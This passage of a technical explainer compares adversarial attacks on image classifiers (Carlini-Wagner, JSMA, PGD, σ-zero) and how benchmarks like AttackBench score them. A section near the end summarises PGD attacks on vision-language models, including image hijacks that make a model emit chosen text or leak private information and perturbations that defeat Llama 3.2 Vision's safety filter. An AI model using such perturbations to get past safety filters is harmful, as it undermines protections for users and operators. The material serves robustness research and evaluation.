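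Cinà and colleagues also tested l-infinity attacks in AttackBench, with the same limit of 2,000 passes per image. Across five CIFAR-10 models, Auto-PGD with a search over budgets scored 97.5%, where 100% would match the best known perturbation on every image. The Carlini-Wagner l-infinity attack scored 62.5%, slightly below the 62.9% for FGSM with a similar search, and found no adversarial example of any size for about 14% of the images.

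The limit on passes especially handicapped the Carlini-Wagner attack. If τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per round, it takes 33 rounds to fall below 8/255. Even if c never had to change, 2,000 passes spread evenly would allow only about 30 gradient steps per round. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the attack performs with the thousands of steps its designers intended, but it does show that a search with PGD is the better use of a small compute budget.

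### Removing pixels one at a time

A changed pixel adds 1 to the l0 distance, whether it changes by 0.01 or 0.5. The derivative of the distance is therefore zero for a pixel that has changed and does not exist for one that has not. Trying every set of pixels isn't practical either, because there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest l0 solution is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

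Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack starts with every pixel free to change. In each round, it runs their l2 attack on the free pixels. It then estimates each pixel's contribution to the success by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, and freezes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value. The attack repeats this until the l2 attack fails, then returns the last success. As in the l-infinity attack, each round starts from the previous solution, and c doubles after a failure.

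| Round | Free pixels | l2 solution | Contributions of the free pixels | Pixel frozen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (−0.144, 0.072, −0.072, −0.036) | 0.576, 0.144, 0.144, 0.036 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | (−0.15, 0.075, −0.075, 0) | 0.6, 0.15, 0.15 | 2, tied with 3 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | (−0.18, 0, −0.09, 0) | 0.72, 0.18 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | (−0.225, 0, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 1 |

After round 4 no free pixels remain, so the attack returns the change to pixel 1, which is the exact l0 answer. The contributions in each round add up to 0.9, the margin the attack must remove. The l2 length grows from 0.18 to 0.225 as the remaining pixels change more to make up for the frozen ones.

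The paper's printed selection rule would do the opposite, because it freezes the pixel with the smallest gᵢ · δᵢ, where g is the gradient of f. Changing a useful pixel lowers f, so its product is negative. In round 1 the products are −0.576, −0.144, −0.144 and −0.036, so the rule would freeze pixel 1, the most useful one. The published code by Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, multiplies absolute values and freezes the pixels with the smallest products, which matches the paper's explanation.

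The code also differs from the paper by taking the gradient of the whole weighted sum, including the distance term. It takes this gradient at an image where the attack has already succeeded. The f term is usually flat there, so only the gradient of the distance remains, which is proportional to the change itself. The program therefore appears to rank pixels by roughly the square of their change. This gives the same order in the four-pixel example, but the difference could matter on a deep network, because Carlini and Wagner report that ranking pixels by their change alone produced l0 distances 1.5 times as large.

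To save time, the program can freeze several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number that changed. If all 784 pixels of a digit have changed, it can freeze nine at once. It freezes fewer if it reaches a pixel with a contribution above 0.01.

For colour images, the program sums a pixel's changes across its three channels before taking the absolute value. If red rises by 0.2 and green falls by 0.2, the changes cancel, and the pixel gets a score of zero however important it was. Treating the channels separately, which is an option, avoids this, but then the attack minimises the number of changed channels rather than pixels.

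### When removal misses the smallest set

The attack never unfreezes a pixel, so an early mistake is permanent. Carlini and Wagner say that it finds a minimal set of pixels but possibly not the smallest one. A set is minimal if removing any one pixel from it would make the attack fail.

Sometimes the result isn't even minimal. Suppose the margin is 0.9 and darkening either of two pixels lowers it. The first has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.2, so it can lower the margin by at most 0.6. The second has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.5, so it can lower the margin by up to 1.0, which is enough on its own.

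The l2 attack changes the first pixel more because each unit of change there has more effect. It darkens that pixel by the full 0.2, for a contribution of 0.6, and the second by 0.15, for a contribution of 0.3. The l0 attack then freezes the second pixel because its contribution is smaller. Changing only the first pixel can't change the classification, so the next round fails and the attack returns both pixels. A pixel's contribution measures its effect in the l2 solution, which can differ from the effect it could have if the others were frozen.

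### Adding pixels with JSMA

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), an earlier l0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, works in the other direction. It starts with no changed pixels and changes more until it succeeds or reaches a limit. In the version Carlini and Wagner describe, it scores pixels in pairs. For pixels p and q, let α be the sum of the target logit's derivatives with respect to the two pixels, and let β be the corresponding sum for all the other logits. JSMA picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with positive α and negative β, then sets both pixels to the minimum or maximum pixel value.

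This rule depends on the individual logits, while the classification depends only on which is highest. In the four-pixel classifier, class B's logit is always 0, so α is zero for every pair and JSMA cannot start, even though changing one pixel would be enough to change the classification. If the logits were g/2 for class A and −g/2 for class B, every prediction and probability would stay the same, but the rule would have at least one pair to choose from.

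Carlini and Wagner point out a similar weakness when there are more classes. If raising a pixel increased the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA would not raise that pixel, even if the model had no chance of predicting that class. A variant that uses probabilities instead of logits avoids this, but its gradients can vanish when the model is very confident.

Scoring pairs also takes a lot of computation. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, so each step requires about 2³⁶, or 70 billion, operations, and Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run JSMA on ImageNet. They found that scoring single pixels instead greatly reduced its success.

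### Projecting onto an l0 limit

PGD can also limit the number of changed pixels to k. After each gradient step, the projection keeps k of the changes and resets every other pixel to its original value. If no pixel has left the valid range, it keeps the k largest changes.

The pixel range of 0 to 1 also affects which pixels the projection keeps. Suppose k is 1 and a step would move one pixel from 0.9 to 1.5 and another from 0.5 to 0.1. The first change is larger, but clipping would reduce it to 0.1. Keeping only the first change gives (1, 0.5), whose squared distance from the unclipped step's result, (1.5, 0.1), is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Keeping only the second gives (0.9, 0.1), with a squared distance of 0.36, so the projection keeps the second.

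Unlike removal, projection allows a pixel to return after the attack has dropped it, but its change in a single step has to exceed the total change of one of the current k pixels. If the selected pixels have already changed by 0.3 and a better one changes by 0.1 per step, the projection resets the better pixel every time. Large steps reduce this problem but make it harder to fine-tune the changes.

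Sparse-PGD separates the choice of which inputs to change from how much to change them. It stores a possible change and a score for every input, and applies only the k changes with the highest scores. Gradient steps update both the changes and the scores. One version updates only the selected changes. The other uses an "unprojected gradient" to update the rest as well, so an input selected later can start with a useful change.

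### A smooth substitute for counting

An older way to find sparse changes is to minimise the l1 distance, which favours changing a single coordinate. On the four-pixel image, this gives the same answer as minimising l0. *SparseFool* (2019) explains that a simple attack of this kind doesn't respect the pixel range. The answer for pixel 1 is a change of −0.225, which is impossible because the pixel starts at 0.2 and can't go below 0.

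σ-zero, the minimum-norm attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth function and minimises

L(x + δ) + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where n is the number of inputs and σ is 0.001. Each fraction is close to 1 for a large change and close to 0 for a tiny one. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02, so the gradient mostly acts on small changes and has little effect on large ones.

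L is the margin plus 1 while the model classifies the input correctly, and zero once it misclassifies it. The gradient of L usually dominates at first, because the second term is divided by n. After misclassification, only the second term has a gradient, so the attack works on reducing the number of changes. Because the attack alternates between the two terms in this way, it doesn't need to search for a weight c.

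The smooth function rarely makes a change exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues used it without the rest of the algorithm, the attack changed every input by a small amount. σ-zero therefore resets every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3. Each iteration does the following:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute value.
2. Take a step against the gradient, with a step size that starts at 1 and shrinks during the run, and clip the image to the valid range.
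3. Reset every change below the threshold to zero.
4. Raise the threshold by 0.01 times the step size if the image is adversarial, or lower it by the same amount if not.

The attack keeps the adversarial example with the fewest changes. On the four-pixel image, the first three iterations are as follows.

| Iteration | Perturbation | Margin | Changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0) | −3.1 | 3 |
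| 2 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | 4.9 | 3 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | −1.1 | 1 |

The first step moves pixel 4 by 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the attack resets it. The image is now adversarial, so the second step is meant to shrink the other three changes. But the step is so large that it pushes them past zero to the opposite end of the range, and the model classifies the image correctly again. The third step follows the margin's gradient, which is twice as steep for pixel 1 as for pixels 2 and 3. Pixel 1 returns to black, while pixels 2 and 3 end up almost exactly at their original values, and the attack resets them. σ-zero has found the smallest number of pixels, but it moves pixel 1 by 0.5 when 0.225 would reach the boundary, because its objective is nearly the same for both changes.

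### What the tests of l0 attacks found

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 models, using 1,000 iterations and the same settings throughout. They let every attack change colour channels separately, so 24 changed inputs can lie in as few as eight pixels. The results therefore aren't directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's pixel counts.

The table gives the median number of changed inputs for four minimum-norm attacks. The elastic-net attack favours a small l1 distance, and FMN is the adjustable-limit attack by Pintor and colleagues. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

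| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training under l-infinity | CIFAR-10, trained to resist l1 attacks | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 90 | 768 | 460 | 4.13 |
| FMN | 26 | 34 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 16 | 22 | 7 | 231.67 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 20 | 5 | 1.18 |

σ-zero needed fewer changes than FMN at a similar cost, and slightly fewer than the Brendel-Bethge attack in a small fraction of the time. The large medians for the elastic-net attack show how poor a substitute the l1 distance can be. A median over a whole test set also depends on ordinary accuracy, because an image that the model already gets wrong needs no changes. It can therefore be low for a model that makes many ordinary mistakes, even if the other images are hard to attack.

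A second set of tests used fixed limits on the number of changed inputs. The table gives success rates in per cent. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients, so it received 2,000 forward passes instead of 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, l-infinity training, 24 inputs | Same model, 100 inputs | CIFAR-10, l1 training, 24 inputs | Same model, 100 inputs | Robust MNIST network, 24 inputs |
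|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with an l0 limit | 38.18 | 87.19 | 34.35 | 68.61 | 61.87 |
| Sparse-PGD, selected inputs only | 66.37 | 99.36 | 50.41 | 97.52 | 67.92 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | 66.33 | 99.75 | 55.89 | 99.56 | 62.25 |
| Sparse-RS | 72.51 | 94.28 | 49.35 | 76.51 | 98.92 |
| σ-zero | 77.08 | 99.95 | 55.69 | 99.07 | 98.11 |

The choice of attack matters most when only a few inputs may be changed. On the first CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero led Sparse-PGD by almost 11 points with 24 inputs and by less than one point with 100. On ImageNet, it still led clearly with 100 inputs. Against the hardest of the four ImageNet models in that comparison, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for the better version of Sparse-PGD.

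The MNIST column shows the risk of testing with only one l0 attack. Random search succeeded on nearly all of the images, but PGD with an l0 limit and both versions of Sparse-PGD each failed on about a third or more. Someone who used only one of those three attacks would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at 32% or higher, when it was at most about 1%.

Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat the fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 configurations. In their printed results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, which cover six models at three limits each, another attack had a higher success rate in four of the 18 cases (Sparse-PGD in three and Sparse-RS in one). σ-zero trailed by at most about two percentage points in these cases, so it was still the strongest attack overall.

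AttackBench also ranks σ-zero first under l0, with a score of 98.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.3% for FMN and 66.7% for PGD with an l0 limit. This ranking is not fully independent, because the AttackBench and σ-zero papers share several authors. The benchmark also covered only six l0 implementations and did not include Sparse-PGD. The high score therefore means that σ-zero usually beat or matched the other attacks tested, and smaller sets of changes may still exist.

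## How the attacks compare in distortion, success rate and cost

σ-zero's lead over Sparse-PGD depended on how many inputs the attacks could change. Other comparisons between attacks depend just as much on test conditions. A fair comparison uses the same model, images, distance measure, goal and budget of forward and backward passes for every attack. It also counts failures in a way that doesn't reward an attack for failing.

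### What has to be equal

The choice of target class alone can triple an attack's measured distortion. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured an average l2 distortion for their attack of 0.17 with the easiest target class for each image, 0.33 with a random one and 0.51 with the hardest. An untargeted attack would therefore look much better than a targeted one even if both searched equally well.

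Attacks that run the same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks use one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others add restarts or an internal search over their settings. Counting passes lets both kinds be compared on the same scale.

Failures are the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose two attacks produce these distortions on five images.

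| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.08 | fails |
| 5 | 0.12 | fails |
| Mean over successes | 0.06 | 0.043 |
| Median, with a failure counted as infinite | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Attack A is better on every image, but attack B has the lower mean because its average excludes the two hardest images, on which it fails. With each failure counted as infinite distortion, the median ranks the attacks correctly. If an attack fails on more than half of the images, its median is infinite.

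### The 2016 distortion tables

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with the best earlier ones on undefended networks. Their networks were 99.5% accurate on MNIST and 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, and they attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. The attacks could change an image by any amount, so an attack failed only if it never produced the target class.

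Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked for FGSM and for the basic iterative method, which they call iterative gradient sign. The table gives the mean l-infinity distortion of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest | ImageNet, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
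| Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 (100%) | 0.0078 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.023 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) | 0.064 (2%) |

With random targets on CIFAR-10, FGSM's mean distortion is about twice that of the other two attacks. This understates the gap because the mean excludes the 49% of cases in which FGSM failed. On ImageNet, the mean covers only the 2% of cases in which FGSM succeeded.

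Most of the improvement over FGSM came from taking repeated steps. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, iterative gradient sign needed only about 8% more distortion than the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gap was wider for the hardest targets and wider still on ImageNet. The ImageNet ratio is approximate because the figures have so few digits.

For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign needed less distortion than the Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.0078 against 0.0092. The difference is only about a third of a grey level, but it contradicts the Carlini-Wagner paper's claim that its attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every distance and dataset. On ImageNet's easiest targets, all three attacks averaged 0.004, or about one grey level, so any difference between them would have been hard to detect.

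The easiest-target figures for CIFAR-10 include the roughly one-fifth of images that the network misclassified before any attack, which lowers every attack's mean distortion.

Under l0, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed far fewer pixels than JSMA. With random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better version of JSMA changed 45 and 58. With the hardest targets, the averages were 33 and 24 for Carlini-Wagner and 100 and 150 for JSMA.

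The size of the CIFAR-10 gap is less certain, because JSMA treats each colour channel as a separate input. Carlini and Wagner say they relaxed their pixel-based count to make such comparisons fair, but their table doesn't show which count they used.

Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels on ImageNet for a random target, about 0.5% of the image. They list JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0%, although they never ran it on that dataset.

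Carlini and Wagner compared their l2 attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary under that assumption, and repeats until the classification changes. Both attacks always succeeded.

| Mean l2 distortion, easiest target or untargeted | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
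| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Carlini and Wagner summarise their l0 and l2 attacks as causing two to ten times less distortion than the best earlier attacks, although the l2 ratio on MNIST is only 1.6. Their attack also used more computation in this comparison, because it ran once for each of the nine wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the closest result. On ImageNet it tried 100 random target classes per image.

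Carlini and Wagner published only rough speed ratios because some of their programs ran hundreds of attacks in parallel and others didn't, and they considered an unfair timing comparison worse than none. Their l2 and l-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their l0 attack was two to ten times slower than their sped-up version of JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, so speed matters mainly when testing a model on many images, such as a set of 10,000.

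### Accuracy within a fixed limit

Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks under each attack, with a fixed l-infinity budget. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, one run | 93.2 (40 steps) | 45.8 (20 steps) |
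| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3 | not reported |
| "CW", one run | 94.0 (40 steps) | 46.8 (30 steps) |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. PGD removed that error but required 20 gradients per image.

On MNIST, lowering accuracy further took many more gradient computations. Moving from FGSM's one gradient to 40 PGD steps lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and a single run of 100 steps brought it to 91.8%. The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 3.9 points more than the 40-step run, but used 50 times as many gradients (2,000 per image).

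For the "CW" rows, Mądry and colleagues took the logit-difference loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack and optimised it with PGD inside the fixed ball. Unlike the published attack, their version doesn't search over c or try to make the perturbation smaller, so the comparison is between two loss functions.

The fairest comparison of the two losses is on MNIST, where both attacks used 40 steps and one run. Cross-entropy was stronger by 0.8 points, and raising κ to 50 lowered accuracy under the logit-difference loss only from 94.0% to 93.9%. On CIFAR-10, the logit-difference loss was one point weaker despite having ten extra steps. Cross-entropy is not stronger against every defence, as the SDM preprint's figures for MART and HAT showed.

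Mądry and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another, as an attacker without access to the target's gradients might do. When the source was an independently trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network, the target's accuracy was 67.0% with FGSM, 64.2% with seven-step PGD and 78.7% with the logit-difference loss. The last two had produced almost the same accuracy in the direct attack, but here they differed by 14.5 points.

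When attacks on MNIST were transferred from a source network with a different design, FGSM was stronger than PGD, leaving the target network with 95.4% accuracy compared with 96.4%. A perturbation fitted closely to one network's loss may lose more of its effect on another, so the ranking of direct attacks doesn't predict the ranking of transferred ones.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

The 2016 tables and those of Mądry and colleagues each cover only a few attacks and measure different things. Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to compare fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on one scale. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models using the whole test set and four ImageNet models using 5,000 photographs. Every attack was untargeted, and nearly all used default settings.

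Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and keeps the closest adversarial example the attack has tried, because some programs return only their last image. When an attack reaches its limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code can finish without crashing but can't make further progress.

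For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the benchmark also searches over perturbation budgets. Under l-infinity, the search starts at 1/255. It halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has one of each, then bisects the interval between them. The search has ten stages that share the 2,000 passes, so an attack without restarts gets about 100 steps per stage.

The score compares curves of robust accuracy against the budget. Let ρ be the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best attack on each image would bring robust accuracy to zero. If S is the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and S* is the area under the curve built from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image, then

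score = (ρε₀ − S) / (ρε₀ − S*).

An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0%. The overall score is the average over the models.

For the five images above, attack A is the best on each one and ε₀ is 0.12. The formula adds up how far each distortion falls below 0.12. Attack A's total is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.07 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.30. Attack B's failures contribute nothing, so its total is 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.23 and its score is 0.23 / 0.30 ≈ 77%. Unlike the mean over successes, the score correctly ranks A above B.

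The score is best used to rank attacks on a given set of models, because it is not a ratio of distances. An attack that always used twice the distortion of attack A would score 53%. If the fifth image needed a distortion of 0.5 instead of 0.12, the same attack would score 90%, although it would still use twice the necessary distortion on every image. One very robust image can therefore make all the reliable attacks look close to optimal.

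### Where each attack ranks

The next table shows each attack's average score across the five CIFAR-10 models, using the library that scored best for that attack. Counting changes of any size, each of these implementations succeeded on at least 88% of the images for every model.

| Attack | l2 score (%) | l-infinity score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM under l-infinity) | 38 | 63 |
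| DeepFool | 41 | 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 82 | 63 |
| PGD | 83 | 93 |
| Basic iterative method | 88 | 95 |
| FMN | 91 | 90 |
| DDN | 93 | not applicable |
| Auto-PGD | 93 | 97 |

Under l-infinity, methods that repeat a sign step inside a ball rank highest. A version of Auto-PGD that tries several target classes scored almost the same as the ordinary one. Under l2 there is no clear winner, because DDN and Auto-PGD have the same average to one decimal place. Auto-PGD was designed for fixed budgets, so its results under both distances show that searching over budgets can turn a good fixed-budget attack into a good minimum-norm one.

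The Carlini-Wagner l2 attack scored above its average on some models. On the undefended network it scored 96.0%, two points behind DDN, and on a network adversarially trained with extra data it was also about two points behind. On a model with a certified defence it scored only 58.2%, compared with 88.7% for DDN. The limit on passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage on every model, whereas DDN was designed for short runs.

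PGD finished slightly behind the older basic iterative method. Even when both came from the Foolbox library, the basic iterative method led by about nine points under l2 and three or four under l-infinity. A random start may be less useful when the aim is a small perturbation, but the two programs' default step sizes could also explain the difference.

FGSM scored low, but it also used little computation. Including its search over ε, it made about 40 forward and 20 backward passes, 3% of the limit Cinà and colleagues set for every attack. Attacks didn't have to use the full limit, and DeepFool also stopped early on most models, after fewer than 100 passes of each kind.

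The top results on ImageNet are similar. DDN ranked first under l2. Under l-infinity, the multi-target version of Auto-PGD scored 99.2%, the basic iterative method 98% and ordinary Auto-PGD 97%. Neither FGSM nor Carlini-Wagner reached the top five under either distance.

AttackBench's results include neither JSMA nor the Carlini-Wagner l0 attack, so the 2016 tables are still the direct comparison between the two.

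Nearly all the leading attacks in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark normalise or project the gradient, so its original size doesn't determine how far the image moves. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Momentum and Adam appear only occasionally. The benchmark didn't test the attacks with one feature removed at a time, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributes to their performance.

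### Different programs for the same attack

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The following scores are also averages over the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack and distance | Higher score (%) | Lower score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, l2 | Foolbox, 88 | ART, 23 |
| FMN, l2 | AdvLib, 91 | Foolbox, 54 |
| PGD, l2 | TorchAttacks, 83 | AdvLib, 55 |
| Auto-PGD, l-infinity | original code, 97 | ART, 77 |
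| PGD, l-infinity | AdvLib, 93 | ART, 88 |

No library is the best for everything. AdvLib has the strongest PGD implementation under l-infinity and the weakest under l2. Someone who used its l2 version might conclude that PGD is much worse than the Carlini-Wagner attack, but with the TorchAttacks version they would find the two almost equal.

Cinà and colleagues found from the code that ART's version of Auto-PGD runs five random starts by default, while the original runs one. The extra starts would help an evaluator with unlimited time. Under a shared limit on passes, however, they use up the passes at the first few distortion budgets, and the search ends before trying smaller ones.

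The difference was larger on ImageNet, where AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% under l2 and 97% under l-infinity, while the original program scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The loss function is a plausible cause, since the original program used cross-entropy and AdvLib defaults to a loss based on differences between logits. It may not be the whole explanation, because the two programs scored within about two points of each other on CIFAR-10 under both distances.

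The ART and AdvLib versions of the Carlini-Wagner l-infinity attack have almost the same average score, about 63%, but their scores on individual models differ. On one adversarially trained model, ART scored 61.7% and AdvLib 0.6%. Both changed the classification of nearly every image, so AdvLib's perturbations must have been very large. AdvLib scored higher on the other four models.

The number of passes doesn't fully determine the running time. On the network trained with extra data, ART's Carlini-Wagner l-infinity attack took almost nine times as long as AdvLib's, though it made only about 9% more passes. Cinà and colleagues also found code that makes an unnecessary backward pass. It computes the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracts them, when a single backward pass through the difference would give the same result.

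The TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on each CIFAR-10 model, so its successes can only have been images that the model already misclassified. Counting these as successes is a flaw in the benchmark. The library is also at fault. Its version matched the original program when run on one image at a time, which suggests that the problem is in how it handles batches.

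Under the formula, an attack that changes nothing should score 0, but the program that never computed a gradient has published l-infinity scores between 56% and 66%. It scored 61.7% on the model where AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.6%. AttackBench's published scores therefore seem to penalize failures too little, and a middling score for an attack with a low success rate means little. Rankings among attacks that nearly always succeed, such as those in the earlier table, should be much less affected.

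### Comparisons from 2025 and attacks on vision-language models

Later comparisons have not always kept conditions equal. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack on five networks, from a small fully connected one to VGG11, a deeper convolutional network. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged five runs of each attack. Vulnerability varied between networks, and simpler designs sometimes resisted the attacks better than complex ones.

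The study by Zarras et al. is better suited to comparing networks than attacks. FGSM and PGD worked within a fixed ε, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had no such limit and could reach a low accuracy by making larger changes. None of the study's six measures, which include accuracy, F1-score and the average probability of the correct class, includes the size of the perturbation.

The average probability has the opposite bias. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, so on the four-pixel image it leaves the correct class with a probability just under 50%, while FGSM with a budget of 0.15 lowers it to 39%. FGSM therefore looks more damaging, although both attacks cause the same error and FGSM changes the image more. All four attacks also came from ART, whose Carlini-Wagner l2 implementation scored about 12 points below AdvLib's in AttackBench.

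PGD has also become a common test for vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about an image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They tested the models on VQA v2, a dataset of open-ended questions about everyday photographs. The attacker knew all the weights and could change the image within an l-infinity limit, but could not change the question.

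The algorithm is the same as for a classifier, except that it raises the model's loss for generating its answer. Success is harder to define because a text answer has no single margin that falls below zero. Fox and colleagues measured how much accuracy on the questions dropped. Llama started with lower accuracy than LLaVA but lost less under attack, particularly at larger budgets.

That experiment compares two models under one attack, so it doesn't show how PGD compares with Carlini-Wagner. The lack of a clear boundary may also favour fixed-budget attacks, because a minimum-norm attack needs a rule for deciding when it has succeeded. For free text, the evaluator has to invent that rule, for example by counting the attack as successful when a chosen sentence appears.

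Fox and colleagues also review earlier results, which give a sense of the budgets involved:

- Schlarmann and Hein (2023) manipulated the captions of OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, with changes as small as 1/255.
- Bailey and colleagues' *Image Hijacks* (2023) used a targeted method based on PGD against a version of LLaVA, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255. More than 80% of attempts succeeded for each of four goals, which included making the model output a chosen text and disclose private information.
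- Chi and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's own safety filter for Llama 3.2 Vision. PGD at 8/255 raised the rate at which it misclassified harmful content from 21% to 70%.

These percentages describe different tasks and can't be ranked against one another.

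## How to tell a failed attack from a robust model

If a network keeps 60% accuracy under PGD, its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 60%. It could be far lower, because a better attack might succeed on images where PGD failed. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted perturbation of an image changes the network's prediction, which is much harder to obtain.

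Occasionally, robust accuracy has both a proven lower bound and an upper bound from attacks. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that had been trained to make its robustness provable. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%, and the strongest combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Most networks have no useful lower bound, so the evaluator has to judge whether the attack worked properly.

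Random testing is a poor substitute for a working attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Gradient-based attacks find rare failures because they use the gradient to direct the search, and they lose that advantage without a useful gradient.

### Defensive distillation

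Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It uses a softmax function that divides every logit z by a constant T, called the temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Use the teacher's probabilities as new labels for the training images. A handwritten 7 might get the label "80% seven, 20% one".
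3. Train a second network of the same design on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Distillation mainly made the logits larger, though its softer labels were intended to reduce overfitting and remove the blind spots that attacks exploit. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. At temperature 1, the division stops but the logits stay large, so the softmax returns probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1.

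The four-pixel classifier shows why this stops an attack. The image (0.9, 0, 1, 1) has a margin of 5. Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the margin to 500 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

| | Original logits | Logits times 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 500 |
| Probability of class B | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Cross-entropy gradient at pixel 1 | −0.027 | −3 × 10⁻²¹⁵ |
| Margin's gradient at pixel 1 | 4 | 400 |
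| l2 distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient in the right-hand column to zero. FGSM then adds ε times the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image. PGD also has no direction to follow. The decision boundary is as close as before, and an attack that uses the margin still has a large gradient.

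L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities failed on distilled networks because of these zero gradients. The version of JSMA that uses logits failed because distillation magnifies changes in very unlikely classes, and these changes mislead the attack. Dividing the logits by T restores FGSM's gradient, but the attack still did poorly, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

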